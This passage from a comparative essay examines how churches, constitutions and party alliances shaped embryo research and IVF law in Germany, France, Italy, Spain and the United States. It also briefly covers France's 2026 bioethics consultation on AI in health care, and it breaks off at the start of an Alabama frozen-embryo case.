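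But the Swiss and German rules later diverged. In 2004 two-thirds of Swiss voters approved a law that lets scientists take stem cells from surplus IVF embryos. The German Act still makes this a crime. Rothmayr attributes the difference partly to the fact that Germans debated the issue in constitutional terms, which gave the embryo stronger protection. Germany had put dignity at the head of its constitution in response to Nazism, and the churches, together with Christian Democrats who had fought the abortion law, argued that this protection of dignity covered embryos.

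The churches still lost a good deal. Both opposed IVF, which the Act allows. Donor sperm also remained legal, though Catholic teaching forbids its use, the Social Democrats wanted it banned, and a Christian Democrat shouted during the debate that "all of us" had misgivings about it. Däubler-Gmelin blamed the coalition with the Free Democrats for this. If she was right, a small liberal party in government had more influence over the rules on donor sperm than both churches and the largest opposition party.

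The Act also fits awkwardly with German abortion law. Since the 1993 ruling, a woman who receives counselling and has an abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy acts unlawfully but goes unpunished, and Robertson reports that the state pays for most such abortions. A scientist who takes apart a five-day embryo, however, can go to prison. Defenders reply that a pregnancy involves the woman's own rights, while nobody's body is at stake in a laboratory, and that counselling may save more fetuses than prosecution would. This explains the lighter treatment of abortion, but the case for protecting embryos outside the body with one of the strictest laws in Europe still depends on their having dignity.

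### Imported stem cells and the cut-off date

The Act's drafters did not foresee embryonic stem cells, which do not count as embryos under the Act because they cannot develop into a whole individual. German scientists could not legally derive these cells but could buy them abroad. By early 2001 the DFG had an application to fund research on them from a team that included Oliver Brüstle, whose patent later led to a European court ruling. The DFG waited for parliament to decide.

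Most members of a Bundestag inquiry commission advised banning imports, while most members of the National Ethics Council advised allowing them for a limited period. Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, had created the council and favoured more freedom for research. The churches' position had not changed. Shortly before the vote, the left-wing weekly Jungle World reported, the main organisation of lay Catholics and the Protestant bishop of Berlin, Wolfgang Huber, urged deputies to reject imports. So did the president of the German Medical Association.

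On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag considered three proposals, each with supporters from several parties. The strictest would have banned all work with embryonic stem cells. The Free Democrats led the most liberal proposal, which would have allowed imports fairly freely. The third, a compromise, allowed scientists to import only existing cells, under strict conditions. The ban had the most support in the first round, but the compromise won the second by 340 votes to 265, evidently because those who wanted freer imports preferred it to a ban.

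The Stem Cell Act followed later that year. It prohibits importing embryonic stem cells, except those derived abroad before 1 January 2002. The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, must approve each project, with advice from a special ethics commission.

Both sides saw a double standard in the compromise. If destroying an embryo deserves prison, it is strange to allow the import of cells obtained by destroying embryos abroad. The Catholic bishops held that importing the cells "countenanced the killing of embryos" and betrayed the values behind the 1990 Act. Critics of that Act had already made a similar charge from the other side. In 1990, Bittner asked whether it was hypocritical to treat infertile Germans with a method that the British had developed through embryo research, and then to boast that Germany did no such research.

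The reply was that the embryos had been destroyed before the cut-off date, so German demand could not cause the destruction of any more. This distinction matters morally, since surgeons may transplant a murder victim's kidneys without approving of murder. But the reply answers the charge of complicity better than the charge of hypocrisy, and it works only if the date stays fixed. If foreign laboratories expect the Bundestag to move the date whenever German scientists need better cells, German demand gives them a reason to destroy more embryos.

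In 2008 the Bundestag moved the cutoff date for imported stem cells. The available cells were few and mostly of poor quality, and in November 2006 the DFG had asked for all the import restrictions to be lifted. The EKD's synod then accepted that a new date might be justified if the old cells proved hopelessly contaminated. In January 2008 Huber, who by then led the EKD, supported moving the date once, although he had opposed all imports before the 2002 vote. Conservative Protestants criticised him, and the Catholic bishops regretted that the two churches no longer shared a position.

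The research minister, Annette Schavan, promised the Bundestag that the change would happen only once. Her fellow Christian Democrat Maria Böhmer asked whether it would break the dam that protected embryos. On 11 April 2008, 346 deputies voted to move the cutoff date to 1 May 2007, while only 118 supported a ban on all embryonic stem cell research. According to Banchoff, Schavan called the Embryo Protection Act the foundation of the whole discussion and said it was not up for debate. The bioethics reference centre DRZE lists only one amendment to that Act, a November 2011 change that let doctors test IVF embryos for serious inherited disease in narrow circumstances.

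### France: a secular state that consults believers

Under a 1905 law, the French Republic recognises no religion and pays no clergy. French secularism, *laïcité*, stops the state from favouring a faith but still allows officials to consult believers. In 1983 President François Mitterrand created the national ethics committee for the life sciences and health (CCNE), the first permanent body of its kind in any country. Most of its forty or so members are doctors, scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The president also appoints five people from what the rules call the main philosophical and spiritual families, in practice usually Catholic, Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and secular thinkers.

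The British regulator has often had a bishop or a rabbi by custom, while secular France reserves seats on the CCNE by law for members from several families of thought, including religious ones. The law gives no church special authority, and atheists have the same standing as Catholics. The CCNE applies the same principle when it takes evidence. The groups it invited for its 2026 consultation included the Fédération française du Droit Humain, a masonic order.

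In its first opinion, in 1984, France's national ethics committee (CCNE) described the embryo as a "potential human person". The phrase allowed for compromise, since a potential person deserves respect but may not have all the rights of an actual one.

The French Parliament passed the country's first bioethics laws in 1994. They added to the Civil Code that the law forbids any attack on a person's dignity and guarantees respect for the human being from the beginning of life. They also banned experiments on embryos, with a narrow exception for studies that did the embryo no harm, so French scientists were almost as restricted as German ones.

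French and German judges read the principle of dignity differently. France's Constitutional Council reviewed the laws in July 1994 and recognised dignity as a constitutional principle. It took the principle from the preamble of the 1946 constitution, which recalls the victory over regimes that had tried to enslave and degrade human beings, so the principle has the same historical origin in France as in Germany. But the Council noted that Parliament had not applied the guarantee of respect from the beginning of life to embryos in the laboratory, and it declined to replace Parliament's judgement with its own, which left each later Parliament free to decide the question again.

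Parliament used that freedom gradually. In 2004 it kept the ban in principle but allowed research on surplus IVF embryos for five years, if the work might lead to major medical progress and no other method would work. A new agency, the Agence de la biomédecine, issued the licences. The same law made reproductive cloning a crime punishable by thirty years in prison. Robertson wrote that year that France had at first been quite negative about embryo research but had come to permit it in specified circumstances. In 2011 Parliament made the exception permanent.

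Because the law banned research but allowed exceptions, the licences were open to legal challenge. The Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, named after a Catholic geneticist, contested them in court, and in 2012 a Paris appeal court annulled one because the agency had not shown that no alternative existed. In 2013 Parliament replaced the ban with a rule that authorises research under conditions. Many of the conditions stayed the same, including surplus embryos, a medical purpose, the couple's consent and a licence, but judges no longer had to treat each project as an exception to a ban.

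The law of August 2021 loosened the rules again. Scientists who work on embryonic stem cells now only have to declare their work to the agency, while research on embryos still needs a licence. Parliament also set a fourteen-day limit on embryo research, thirty-one years after Britain did. The law still forbids creating embryos for research by fertilisation.

### Revision on a timetable

French bioethics law changes this often partly because legislators scheduled reviews. The 1994 laws required Parliament to re-examine the subject within five years. Parliament took ten, then revised the law again in 2011 and 2021. The 2021 law calls for another review by 2028.

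France introduced public consultation later than scheduled revision. The first national consultation, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, took place in 2009, according to the CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024*. The 2011 law, in a provision quoted in full at an Assemblée nationale hearing, made consultation compulsory before any reform on ethical questions raised by progress in biology, medicine and health. The CCNE runs the debates and reports on them to Parliament. It must hold them every five years even if no reform is planned.

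The consultation procedure has not controlled the most important decisions. Parliament passed the 2013 change, which came from a private member's bill, without a new consultation. An ordinary statute created the duty to consult, so a later Parliament can ignore it. The 2018 consultation hardly touched embryo research. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, counted between one and five public debates on stem cells and embryo research, while about a quarter of all the debates dealt with assisted reproduction. The newspaper also reported that the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, admitted activists had sometimes monopolised the floor in the debates on assisted reproduction. He later said that the committee had sought majority agreement, not consensus, for its own opinion.

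A fixed timetable nevertheless forces supporters of a ban to defend it again every few years. German opponents of embryo research never had to defend theirs on a schedule. The Bundestag reopened the subject in 2001 because a research team had asked for funding, and again in 2008 because the imported cells were of poor quality.

Germany and France have opposite church–state arrangements but started from similar bans, so the arrangement cannot by itself explain the strictness of their first laws. It may have mattered more afterwards, when France loosened its rules much further than Germany, where churches had a public standing that French ones lacked. But in 2008 the leader of Germany's Protestants supported loosening the rules, while some of the firmest resistance came from secular Greens such as Volker Beck, who argued from the constitution. Differences in legal design explain the divergence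 at least as well. In Germany, the prevailing reading of dignity covered the laboratory embryo, and the criminal law enforcing it had no review date. In France, judges left the embryo's status to Parliament, which had committed itself to reviewing the law. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of legal design from that of the churches' standing.

### The 2026 consultation and AI

The latest consultation ran through the first half of 2026. According to the CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026), it included 330 events with about 20,000 participants, 118 hearings, and a panel of thirty citizens chosen by lot. Its ten themes were genetic testing, reproduction, neuroscience, stem cells, organ transplants, digital technology and AI in health, the environment, restraint in medical treatment, prevention, and health in the overseas territories.

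Participants in the French debates broadly supported research on human embryonic cells if it aimed at treatments. The CCNE found that they argued less about the cells' origin or status than about what scientists might build with them, such as structures that imitate an embryo or a brain. It warns that the participants do not represent the French population. Even so, the debates had largely moved on from moral status, the question on which the German Act rested.

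AI was on the agenda only as a matter of health care. AI and robotisation had already been one of the nine themes in 2018, according to AP-HP's *Rapport de la phase de consultation citoyenne des Etats généraux* (2018). In 2026 participants welcomed AI that helps doctors diagnose disease, provided a human remains in control and no machine replaces the doctor. They worried about the privacy of medical data, dependence on private technology companies, and whether patients can really consent to a system that nobody can explain to them. In its Opinion 153, which followed the consultation, the CCNE again included AI among the subjects and offered the text as a "compass" for the next bioethics law.

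Other questions about AI go to a separate national committee, which in 2024 succeeded a pilot committee on digital ethics that began work under the CCNE in 2019. The duty to consult the public covers reforms in biology, medicine and health, so a French government could send Parliament a bill to regulate frontier AI without holding *États généraux*.

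## Italy: a law backed by the Church and cut back by the courts

In 2004, the year France first allowed some embryo research, the Italian Parliament banned it, along with several treatments that clinics elsewhere in western Europe routinely offered. Catholics in both the government and the opposition voted for the law, and the bishops then helped defeat a referendum against it. Over the next eleven years, judges struck down much of the law.

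Catholicism stopped being Italy's state religion in 1984, under a new agreement with the Vatican. Unlike the Church of England, whose bishops sit in Britain's Parliament, the Catholic Church has no seats in Italy's, so it influenced the law through the convictions of legislators and, later, voters.

### From no law to a strict one

Italian clinics had practised IVF for about twenty years without a statute. Earlier bills had failed and courts had contradicted one another (Riezzo, Neri and colleagues, *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction*, 2016). The gynaecologist Severino Antinori became famous for helping a 62-year-old woman have a baby, and DiMarco, in *The Tides of Vatican Influence in Italian Reproductive Matters*, traces the law's age limit to that case. Many people who had no interest in Catholic teaching wanted some regulation.

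Law 40 of 2004 allowed IVF but kept it as close as possible to ordinary conception. Only infertile opposite-sex couples of childbearing age who were married or living together could have treatment. A doctor could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer all of them to the womb together. Freezing embryos was an offence unless an unforeseeable health problem prevented the transfer. The law also banned donated eggs and sperm, surrogacy, selection among embryos, and any research that did not serve the embryo itself. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Controversial Italian fertility bill becomes law*, doctors who used donated eggs or sperm risked fines of up to €600,000. Scientists who cloned embryos risked ten to twenty years in prison, but patients generally went unpunished.

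Under these rules, a woman whose embryo transfer failed had no frozen embryos to use, so she had to repeat the hormone treatment and egg collection to try again. Couples who carried a genetic disease but could conceive naturally could not use IVF. In May 2004 a judge in Catania refused to let an infertile couple test their embryos for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, although Italian abortion law might later have let the woman end the pregnancy because of the disease.

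*Italy enacts new law on medically assisted reproduction* (Boggio, 2005) noted that Parliament had also failed to define an embryo. German and Swiss clinics could freeze eggs that a sperm had entered but whose nuclei had not yet fused, because their countries' laws did not count these eggs as embryos. Nobody knew whether Italian clinics could do the same. Carlo Flamigni, a fertility specialist who sat on the National Bioethics Committee, said he would tell the authorities in Bologna that he had frozen such an egg and let a judge decide.

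### Catholics on both sides of Parliament

Christian Democracy, the Catholic party that had dominated Italian governments since the war, collapsed in 1994, and its politicians split between the two main coalitions. Law 40 therefore relied on a cross-party alliance, which Italians call a "transversal party", rather than on a single Catholic party. Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government supported the bill, and so did Catholics in the opposition. The Senate approved it in December 2003 by 169 votes to 92. The Independent attributed the size of the majority to members of the Margherita, a centre-left party with many former Christian Democrats. The Chamber of Deputies followed in February 2004 by 277 to 222, with three abstentions, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2004).

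Anti-abortion groups had worked on the bill for years, according to the National Catholic Register's *Italians Tackle Unregulated In Vitro Fertilization Industry*. But the law departs from Church teaching by accepting conception without sex, which *Donum Vitae* had rejected even for married couples, and by letting unmarried couples have treatment. Boggio attributes these provisions to a bargain with liberal members of Parliament. Catholic members could justify it by citing the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), in which John Paul II wrote that a politician who cannot abolish a permissive abortion law may support one that limits its harm. Italy had almost no limits on IVF, so from the bishops' point of view nearly any statute was an improvement.

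Six members of the National Bioethics Committee signed a letter saying that the law breached the separation of church and state, while the committee's chairman publicly supported the law. Bittner had made a similar charge in the Bundestag in 1990.

### The referendum of June 2005

Italian voters can repeal all or part of a statute by referendum, but they cannot write a new one. A campaign needs 500,000 signatures to force a vote, and the result counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. The Radicals, a small libertarian party that had campaigned for abortion rights, collected the signatures and proposed five questions.

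In January 2005 the Constitutional Court rejected the referendum question that would have repealed the whole law, because it thought the constitution required some legal protection in this field. It admitted the other four, according to *The New Italian Guidelines for Assisted Reproduction Technologies (ART)*. Voters could choose to lift the limits on embryo research, lift the limits on treatment (including the three-embryo rule), remove the law's statement that the embryo has rights, and allow donated eggs and sperm.

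The Church had lost referendums like this before. In 1974, on a turnout of 88 per cent, 59 per cent of voters kept the law that allowed divorce. In 1981, on a turnout of 79 per cent, only 32 per cent supported a Catholic proposal to restrict abortion. In 2005 Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the president of the Italian bishops' conference, asked Catholics to stay at home rather than vote no. Priests repeated the message in church under the slogan "Life cannot be put to a vote: don't vote", and Benedict XVI, who had become pope that April, supported the bishops.

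Politicians again split across party lines. Gianfranco Fini, the foreign minister and leader of the right-wing National Alliance, said he would vote for repeal and that the Church had no business telling people not to vote. The Margherita's leader, Francesco Rutelli, said he would abstain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fertility Law Divides Italians*.

Only 25.9 per cent of the electorate voted on 12 and 13 June, the Catholic news agency AgenSIR reported in *Life has won*. All four proposals failed, although between 78 and 89 per cent of those who voted supported repeal on each question. Support was lowest on the question about donated eggs and sperm.

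Abstention was the better tactic because of the quorum. A "no" campaign has to persuade more people than the other side does, but a campaign for abstention also benefits from people who stay home for other reasons, such as illness or indifference. If 40 per cent of the electorate would have stayed away anyway, the bishops needed only another 10 per cent to do so, even if everyone else wanted repeal. Abstention also made it hard to keep a vote private, since in a village where opponents were staying at home, anyone seen at the polling station was probably voting yes.

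The abstentions also concealed how many Italians agreed with the bishops, because nobody can tell a convinced abstainer from an indifferent one. Rocco Buttiglione, a Catholic minister, nevertheless said the abstentions proved that "a very wide majority" confirmed the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Too Few Voting, Effort to Ease Italian Fertility Law Fails*. Surveys cited by Sarah Pozzoli, writing for openDemocracy, suggested that the campaign for abstention had influenced more than a third of the electorate. Fewer than a quarter had voted for repeal, so the bishops might have won a straight contest too, though such a contest would also have brought out more supporters of repeal.

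The bishops' appeal may not have decided the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Europe, Italy now a guardian of embryo rights* concluded that it probably had, but also pointed to difficult technical questions and to voters tired by a run of regional and local elections. No Italian referendum had reached the quorum since 1995. About a quarter of the electorate voted in a 2003 referendum on employment law, in which the bishops did not campaign. The bishops may only have ensured a failure that was already likely.

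### Patients who went abroad

Couples who could pay went abroad. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2005 that the number of women making such trips was said to have tripled since the law took effect. The most specific later figures come from Maria Paola Costantini, the lawyer who brought the case against the donor ban. *Italy scraps ban on donor-assisted reproduction* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports her conservative estimate that 4,000 couples had gone abroad for a donor in 2012, and her statement that 62 per cent of couples seeking the procedure in Spain (presumably of those from abroad) were Italian. Because these figures come from an advocate, they show the rough scale at best.

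IVF treatment in Italy also became less successful. In 2007 the health minister, Livia Turco, told Parliament that the pregnancy rate among couples using IVF had dropped from 24.8 per cent in 2003 to 21.2 per cent in 2005 (Italy Magazine, *2004 IVF law under renewed fire, drop in pregnancies*, 2007). Comparing two years cannot prove that the law caused the drop, but doctors had predicted one because they could no longer choose the strongest embryos or keep spare ones.

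### What the judges removed, and why

Italian citizens cannot challenge a statute directly in the Constitutional Court. An ordinary judge hearing a case refers the question if they doubt that a provision is constitutional. Patients and clinics used this route repeatedly.

The three-embryo limit was the first major rule to fall, in 2009. An association of fertility specialists had sued in an administrative court in Rome. The Constitutional Court's *Sentenza N. 151 Anno 2009* (2009) sets out the Rome court's reasoning. Parliament let doctors transfer three embryos knowing that most would probably die, so, the Rome court argued, it had already accepted that an embryo's protection could give way to a reasonable chance of pregnancy. Parliament therefore could not sensibly impose one number on every patient, because that gave older women and women with weaker embryos a worse chance. The court also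 argued that the ban on freezing exposed women to repeated hormone treatment, which can be dangerous, for legal rather than medical reasons.

A federation of anti-abortion groups replied that the limit protected women, since gentler hormone treatment is enough to produce three eggs and fewer embryos mean fewer multiple pregnancies. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because the law required doctors to transfer all three embryos even to young women, who were the most likely to have triplets.

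The Constitutional Court struck down the limit and the duty to transfer all the embryos at once, on grounds of women's health and equal treatment. As BioDiritto's *Italian Constitutional Court* (2009) explains, the Court kept the principle that doctors should create no more embryos than strictly necessary. Doctors now decide how many are necessary for each patient.

In 2014 the Court removed the ban on donors for couples with absolute and irreversible infertility. The law's stated purpose was to help infertile couples, but the ban excluded those with the most serious infertility. The Court also thought the ban was a disproportionate way to protect children, since adoption law already offered a model for letting them learn about their genetic origins. A Catholic University paper, *The "child at all costs" and "medically assisted procreation"*, objects that the judges treated the child as the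 object of other people's rights, and that they should have left the choice to Parliament, as the European Court of Human Rights did in a 2011 case on Austria's restrictions on donation. The second objection is serious, because the Italian judges went further than European human rights law required.

In *Case of Costa and Pavan v. Italy* (2012), two healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis complained to the European Court that Italy would not let them test embryos for the disease. The court found the law incoherent because it barred the couple from rejecting an affected embryo but allowed the woman to abort an affected fetus. In 2015 the Constitutional Court opened IVF to fertile couples who carry a disease serious enough to justify an abortion, and lifted the criminal penalty for selecting embryos to avoid such diseases.

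### What still stands

The ban on embryo research has survived. Adelina Parrillo, whose partner had died in a bombing in Iraq, wanted to give their five frozen embryos to science, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against her in *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015). The following year, in *Judgment No. 84 Year 2016* (2016), the Constitutional Court left Parliament to decide whether scientists could use embryos that parents had refused to have implanted and that were diseased or of unknown health.

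Parliament has not decided, and the number of stored embryos keeps growing. *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* (Montanari Vergallo, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Italian clinics froze 61,212 embryos in 2023, about 60 per cent of those suitable for transfer. Clinics may not give embryos to researchers, so unwanted embryos stay in storage until they are no longer viable. Parliament wrote Law 40 partly to prevent such a surplus, but the limit is gone and the research ban is still in force.

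The restrictions on who may have treatment have also survived. The Court refused to extend IVF to female couples in 2019 and to single women in 2025. In the later case, *Judgment No 69 Year 2025* (2025), it reasoned that Parliament could take a cautious view of the interests of future children, but that the constitution would also allow Parliament to admit single women. On the same day, the Court ruled that when two women have treatment legally abroad and the child is born in Italy, both can be its legal mothers.

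Parliament has made the law on surrogacy stricter. In October 2024 the Senate voted by 84 to 58 to punish Italians who use a surrogate abroad, even where surrogacy is legal (ANSA, *Senate gives final OK to bill against surrogacy*, 2024). Meanwhile IVF has become routine. Assisted reproduction led to 17,660 births in 2024, 4.8 per cent of the national total (Quotidiano Sanità, *PMA. Nel 2024 nati 17.660 bambini, il 4,8% di tutte le nascite*, 2026).

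The provisions the courts struck down each harmed patients who could describe the damage to a judge, and each contradicted something else in Italian law, such as the stated aim of treating infertility or the right to an abortion. The research ban harmed no patient so directly. Political disagreement made these weaknesses worse. A narrow majority in the Chamber had passed the law over objections from doctors, who knew which parts harmed patients and had good reason to help them sue. Parliament was then too divided to repair it. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues call correction by lawsuit slow, costly for the couples who bring the cases, and a source of uncertainty for everyone else.

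But narrow support does not fully explain the rulings. Germany's governing parties also passed the Embryo Protection Act alone, with an almost identical three-embryo limit that no court has struck down. German clinics could freeze fertilized eggs before the nuclei fused, so the limit burdened their patients less. The German opposition had also wanted a stricter law.

### Spain and the Catholic vote

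About four in five Spaniards called themselves Catholic in the early 2000s, not far below the Italian figure, yet Spain's law was among the most liberal in Europe. In 1988 a Socialist majority allowed donated eggs and sperm and the treatment of single women. In 2003 the conservative People's Party limited doctors to three embryos per cycle but allowed research on embryos already in storage. The Socialists returned to power in 2004, removed the limit in 2006, and in 2007 allowed scientists to make stem cells by research cloning, despite the bishops' opposition.

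Spain's rules changed with the party in office, while its Catholic majority stayed much the same. In Italy, the centre-left governed from 2006 to 2008 without amending Law 40. Its coalition included the Margherita, many of whose members had voted for the law. Catholic politicians in Spain mostly belonged to one party, which could lose an election, but those in Italy belonged to both the centre-left and the centre-right. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that alliances between politicians explain these laws better than the number of Catholics does.

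Spanish conservatives also challenged their country's 1988 law in court, but in 1999 the Constitutional Court upheld nearly all of it. Litigation can help the religious side too. In 2000, constitutional judges in Costa Rica struck down the decree permitting IVF, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned the resulting ban in 2012.

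## United States: religious voters and limits on federal money

After the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, American opponents of abortion could no longer ban it, so they tried to cut off public funding for it. In 1976 Congress added the Hyde Amendment to the health department's annual budget, stopping federal health insurance for the poor from covering most abortions. Challengers argued that this violated the First Amendment by writing Catholic doctrine into law. In 1980 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a law does not establish a religion merely because it coincides with what some religions teach.

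Limits on federal money suited religious voters in the United States, which has no established church, no seats in Congress reserved for bishops and no constitutional article on dignity. These voters did have many votes, and legislators can pass a budget clause without agreeing on when life begins. A senator who opposes criminal penalties for embryo research may still think that people who regard it as killing should not have to pay for it.

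### A board with no members

From 1975 a federal rule required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any proposal for IVF research before the government could fund it. The health department appointed the board in 1978. In 1979 the board reported that such research was acceptable if it aimed to make IVF safe and effective, used eggs and sperm only from married couples, and kept no embryo in the laboratory beyond fourteen days. Mary Warnock's committee proposed the same 14-day limit five years later.

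*Embryo and Fetus* explains that the board thought it irresponsible to offer IVF to patients without testing it. The board also reasoned that because many embryos die in natural conception, doctors could accept similar losses in pursuit of a pregnancy. The second argument is weak against anyone who thinks an embryo is a person, because a high rate of natural death does not normally make deliberate killing acceptable.

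The department received many letters of protest and never acted on the report. The board's charter expired in 1980, under the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and nobody appointed a new board. Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, refused to carry out the recommendations. Because the rule requiring a review stayed in force, no proposal could qualify for federal money, and Reagan could keep it that way without a new law or a vote.

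The Catholic Church had less to do with this than one might expect. Banchoff writes that American bishops at first criticised IVF as an artificial way to have children, and began campaigning against embryo research as an attack on life only in the mid-1980s. Before then, officials were already avoiding the subject because they feared abortion politics. The political scientist Andrea Bonnicksen described IVF in those years as "a pariah attached to the politically dangerous issue of abortion".

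### The Dickey–Wicker rider

In 1993 a Democratic Congress dropped the requirement for a board review, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) appointed the Human Embryo Research Panel to advise on what to fund. The panel took a middle view of the embryo's moral status. Its most disputed recommendation, in 1994, was to let scientists fertilise eggs purely for research in a few cases where the work could not be done otherwise. One example was research on ripening eggs in the laboratory, which could spare women heavy doses of hormones. Scientists can tell whether the ripening worked only by trying to fertilise the egg.

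The Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups attacked the report. President Bill Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research but left most work on surplus embryos eligible for grants. By then Republicans had won both houses of Congress, and two of them, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, wanted to block funding for that work too.

Their rider, a clause added to the health department's budget, became law in January 1996. It bars federal money for making embryos for research and for research in which embryos "are destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk" beyond what the government allows for a fetus in the womb. It covers embryos made by cloning, which British legislators had failed to mention in 1990. The rider creates no criminal offenses and does not restrict privately funded research.

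The rider expires with each year's budget, and Congress has always renewed it, even when Democrats controlled both houses from 2007 to 2010. American supporters of research therefore had more frequent chances to loosen the law than French supporters did, but they did not use them, probably because trying to change the rider could have held up the whole health budget.

### Bush, Obama and the meaning of "are destroyed"

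James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin obtained the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using private money to comply with the rider. In 1999 the health department's lawyers advised that stem cells are not embryos, and that the government could therefore pay scientists to study the cells as long as somebody else paid to destroy the embryos.

George W. Bush, an evangelical Christian who opposed the research, inherited this reading. In August 2001 he allowed federal money only for cells that scientists had already obtained by the day of his speech. Five months later, German legislators used much the same reasoning to set their own cut-off date. American officials spoke of more than sixty eligible cell lines, but only about twenty proved usable. Bush's government was the first to award grants for embryonic stem cell research, though he is often remembered for banning the funding.

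Congress twice passed bills to fund research on newer stem cell lines from surplus embryos. Bush vetoed the first in July 2006, his first veto as president, and the second in June 2007. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both houses, so a president with a religious objection could block a bill that both had passed if just over a third of one house supported him.

Barack Obama lifted Bush's date limit by executive order in March 2009. NIH then agreed to fund work on any line from a surplus IVF embryo if the donors had given proper consent. James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, sued. A Christian embryo adoption agency joined the suit, but the courts let only the scientists continue, because they competed for the same grants and could lose money.

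In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, halted the funding because he considered work on the cells and the destruction of the embryo to be parts of one piece of research. An appeals court overturned his order by two votes to one in 2011. The majority pointed out that Congress had written "are destroyed", in the present tense, but these embryos had been destroyed before the funded work began. Congress had also renewed the rider for years knowing how officials read it. The dissenting judge accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She had a point about ordinary language, since the scientists would have no cells if the embryos had not been destroyed, but the argument about renewal is hard to answer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013.

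### Was the United States restrictive?

Private laboratories worked under almost no national rules during this period. In January 2008 a team in the United States announced the first confirmed cloned human embryo, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon used private money to obtain stem cells from cloned embryos. Both experiments would have been crimes in Germany. Most American scientists don't grow embryos past fourteen days because of professional guidelines, but Congress never made the limit law.

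IVF clinics are lightly regulated too. A 1992 law requires them to report their success rates, but a clinic that refuses risks little more than having its name published. Federal rules require clinics to test donors for infections, but no federal law limits how many embryos a doctor may transfer. In 2009 a Californian woman gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred twelve embryos, and the state medical board later took away his licence.

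Congress has also used one rider to restrict private laboratories. Since December 2015, the rider has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials in which embryos carry inheritable genetic changes. No company can legally begin such a trial without the agency's review, so the rider blocks the mitochondrial treatment that Britain approved in 2015.

Religion made the United States restrictive in its federal grants, and the mitochondrial clause is a real ban, but the country was more permissive than most of Europe on private embryo research. Religious conflict may have helped keep it that way. People who think an embryo is a person cannot easily vote for a licensing authority, because a licence would permit what they regard as killing. Supporters of research had reason to fear that any bill might be amended into a ban. Congress did not even outlaw cloning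 to produce babies, because the two sides could not agree on whether to ban cloning for research as well.

Some reasons the United States has no British-style fertility authority do not involve religion. States license doctors, the country has no national health service that must decide which fertility treatments to offer, and fertility doctors preferred to write their own guidelines. These conditions would have made such an authority unlikely even if all Americans had agreed about embryos.

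Few people who thought about the limits on federal money were satisfied with the result. In 2002 President Bush's bioethics council was split over cloning, but both sides noted that private embryo research was essentially unregulated. The minority thought it "inappropriate to halt promising embryo research in one arena" while such research continued unregulated elsewhere.

### State laws and state money

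With no national statute, each state could choose its own policy. In November 2004, 59 per cent of voters in California, the state with the most Catholics, approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, although the Catholic bishops opposed the measure. In 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion by a much narrower margin.

In 2000, South Dakota made it a crime to do research that destroys embryos. A 1986 Louisiana law had gone further by giving IVF embryos the status of legal persons and forbidding anyone to destroy them deliberately. Louisiana clinics could still offer IVF, and many sent their surplus embryos to other states for storage.

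Voters in religious states sometimes supported embryo research. In 2006 Missouri, which has many Southern Baptists and Catholics, narrowly approved a constitutional amendment protecting any stem cell research that federal law allows. Two years later Michigan's voters loosened one of the country's oldest bans on embryo research, although the state's bishops campaigned to keep it. In both campaigns, supporters of research talked about sick patients, and churches had to argue against treatments their own members might need.

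### What devout Americans think

In a 2013 national survey by the Pew Research Center, 49 per cent of adults called abortion morally wrong, 22 per cent said so of embryonic stem cell research, and 12 per cent of IVF (Silber Mohamed 2018, *Embryonic Politics*). Many respondents did not regard IVF as a moral issue.

Silber Mohamed found that evangelical Protestants and the most devout respondents were the most likely to condemn abortion, stem cell research and IVF. Religion affected views of abortion most and views of IVF least. Women were less likely than men to call IVF wrong, and Latinos were more likely to do so than non-Hispanic whites. People seem to consider the purpose of each procedure as well as the fate of the embryo, since abortion ends a pregnancy, stem cell research may lead to a cure, and IVF produces a baby.

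Someone who believes that life begins at fertilisation cannot easily defend this pattern, since ordinary IVF in America discards embryos. Many people may never have connected IVF with the destruction of embryos. In May 2024 Gallup found that 82 per cent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 per cent thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos. It is also possible that people do not really believe an embryo is a person and use the language of personhood mainly about abortion.

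Politicians divided in similar ways. In July 2005 Bill Frist, a surgeon and the Republican leader in the Senate, broke with Bush and backed federal money for stem cell research, though he said that human life begins at conception. By 2008, as Banchoff notes, both presidential candidates wanted to fund research on surplus embryos and opposed making embryos for research. Jewish groups and liberal Protestants had long supported the research, and more Christians were accepting the idea of a religious duty to heal.

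### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic through an unsecured door and took several embryos out of a freezer. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped them on the floor. Three couples sued the clinic under an 1872 law that lets parents claim punitive damages for the death of a child.

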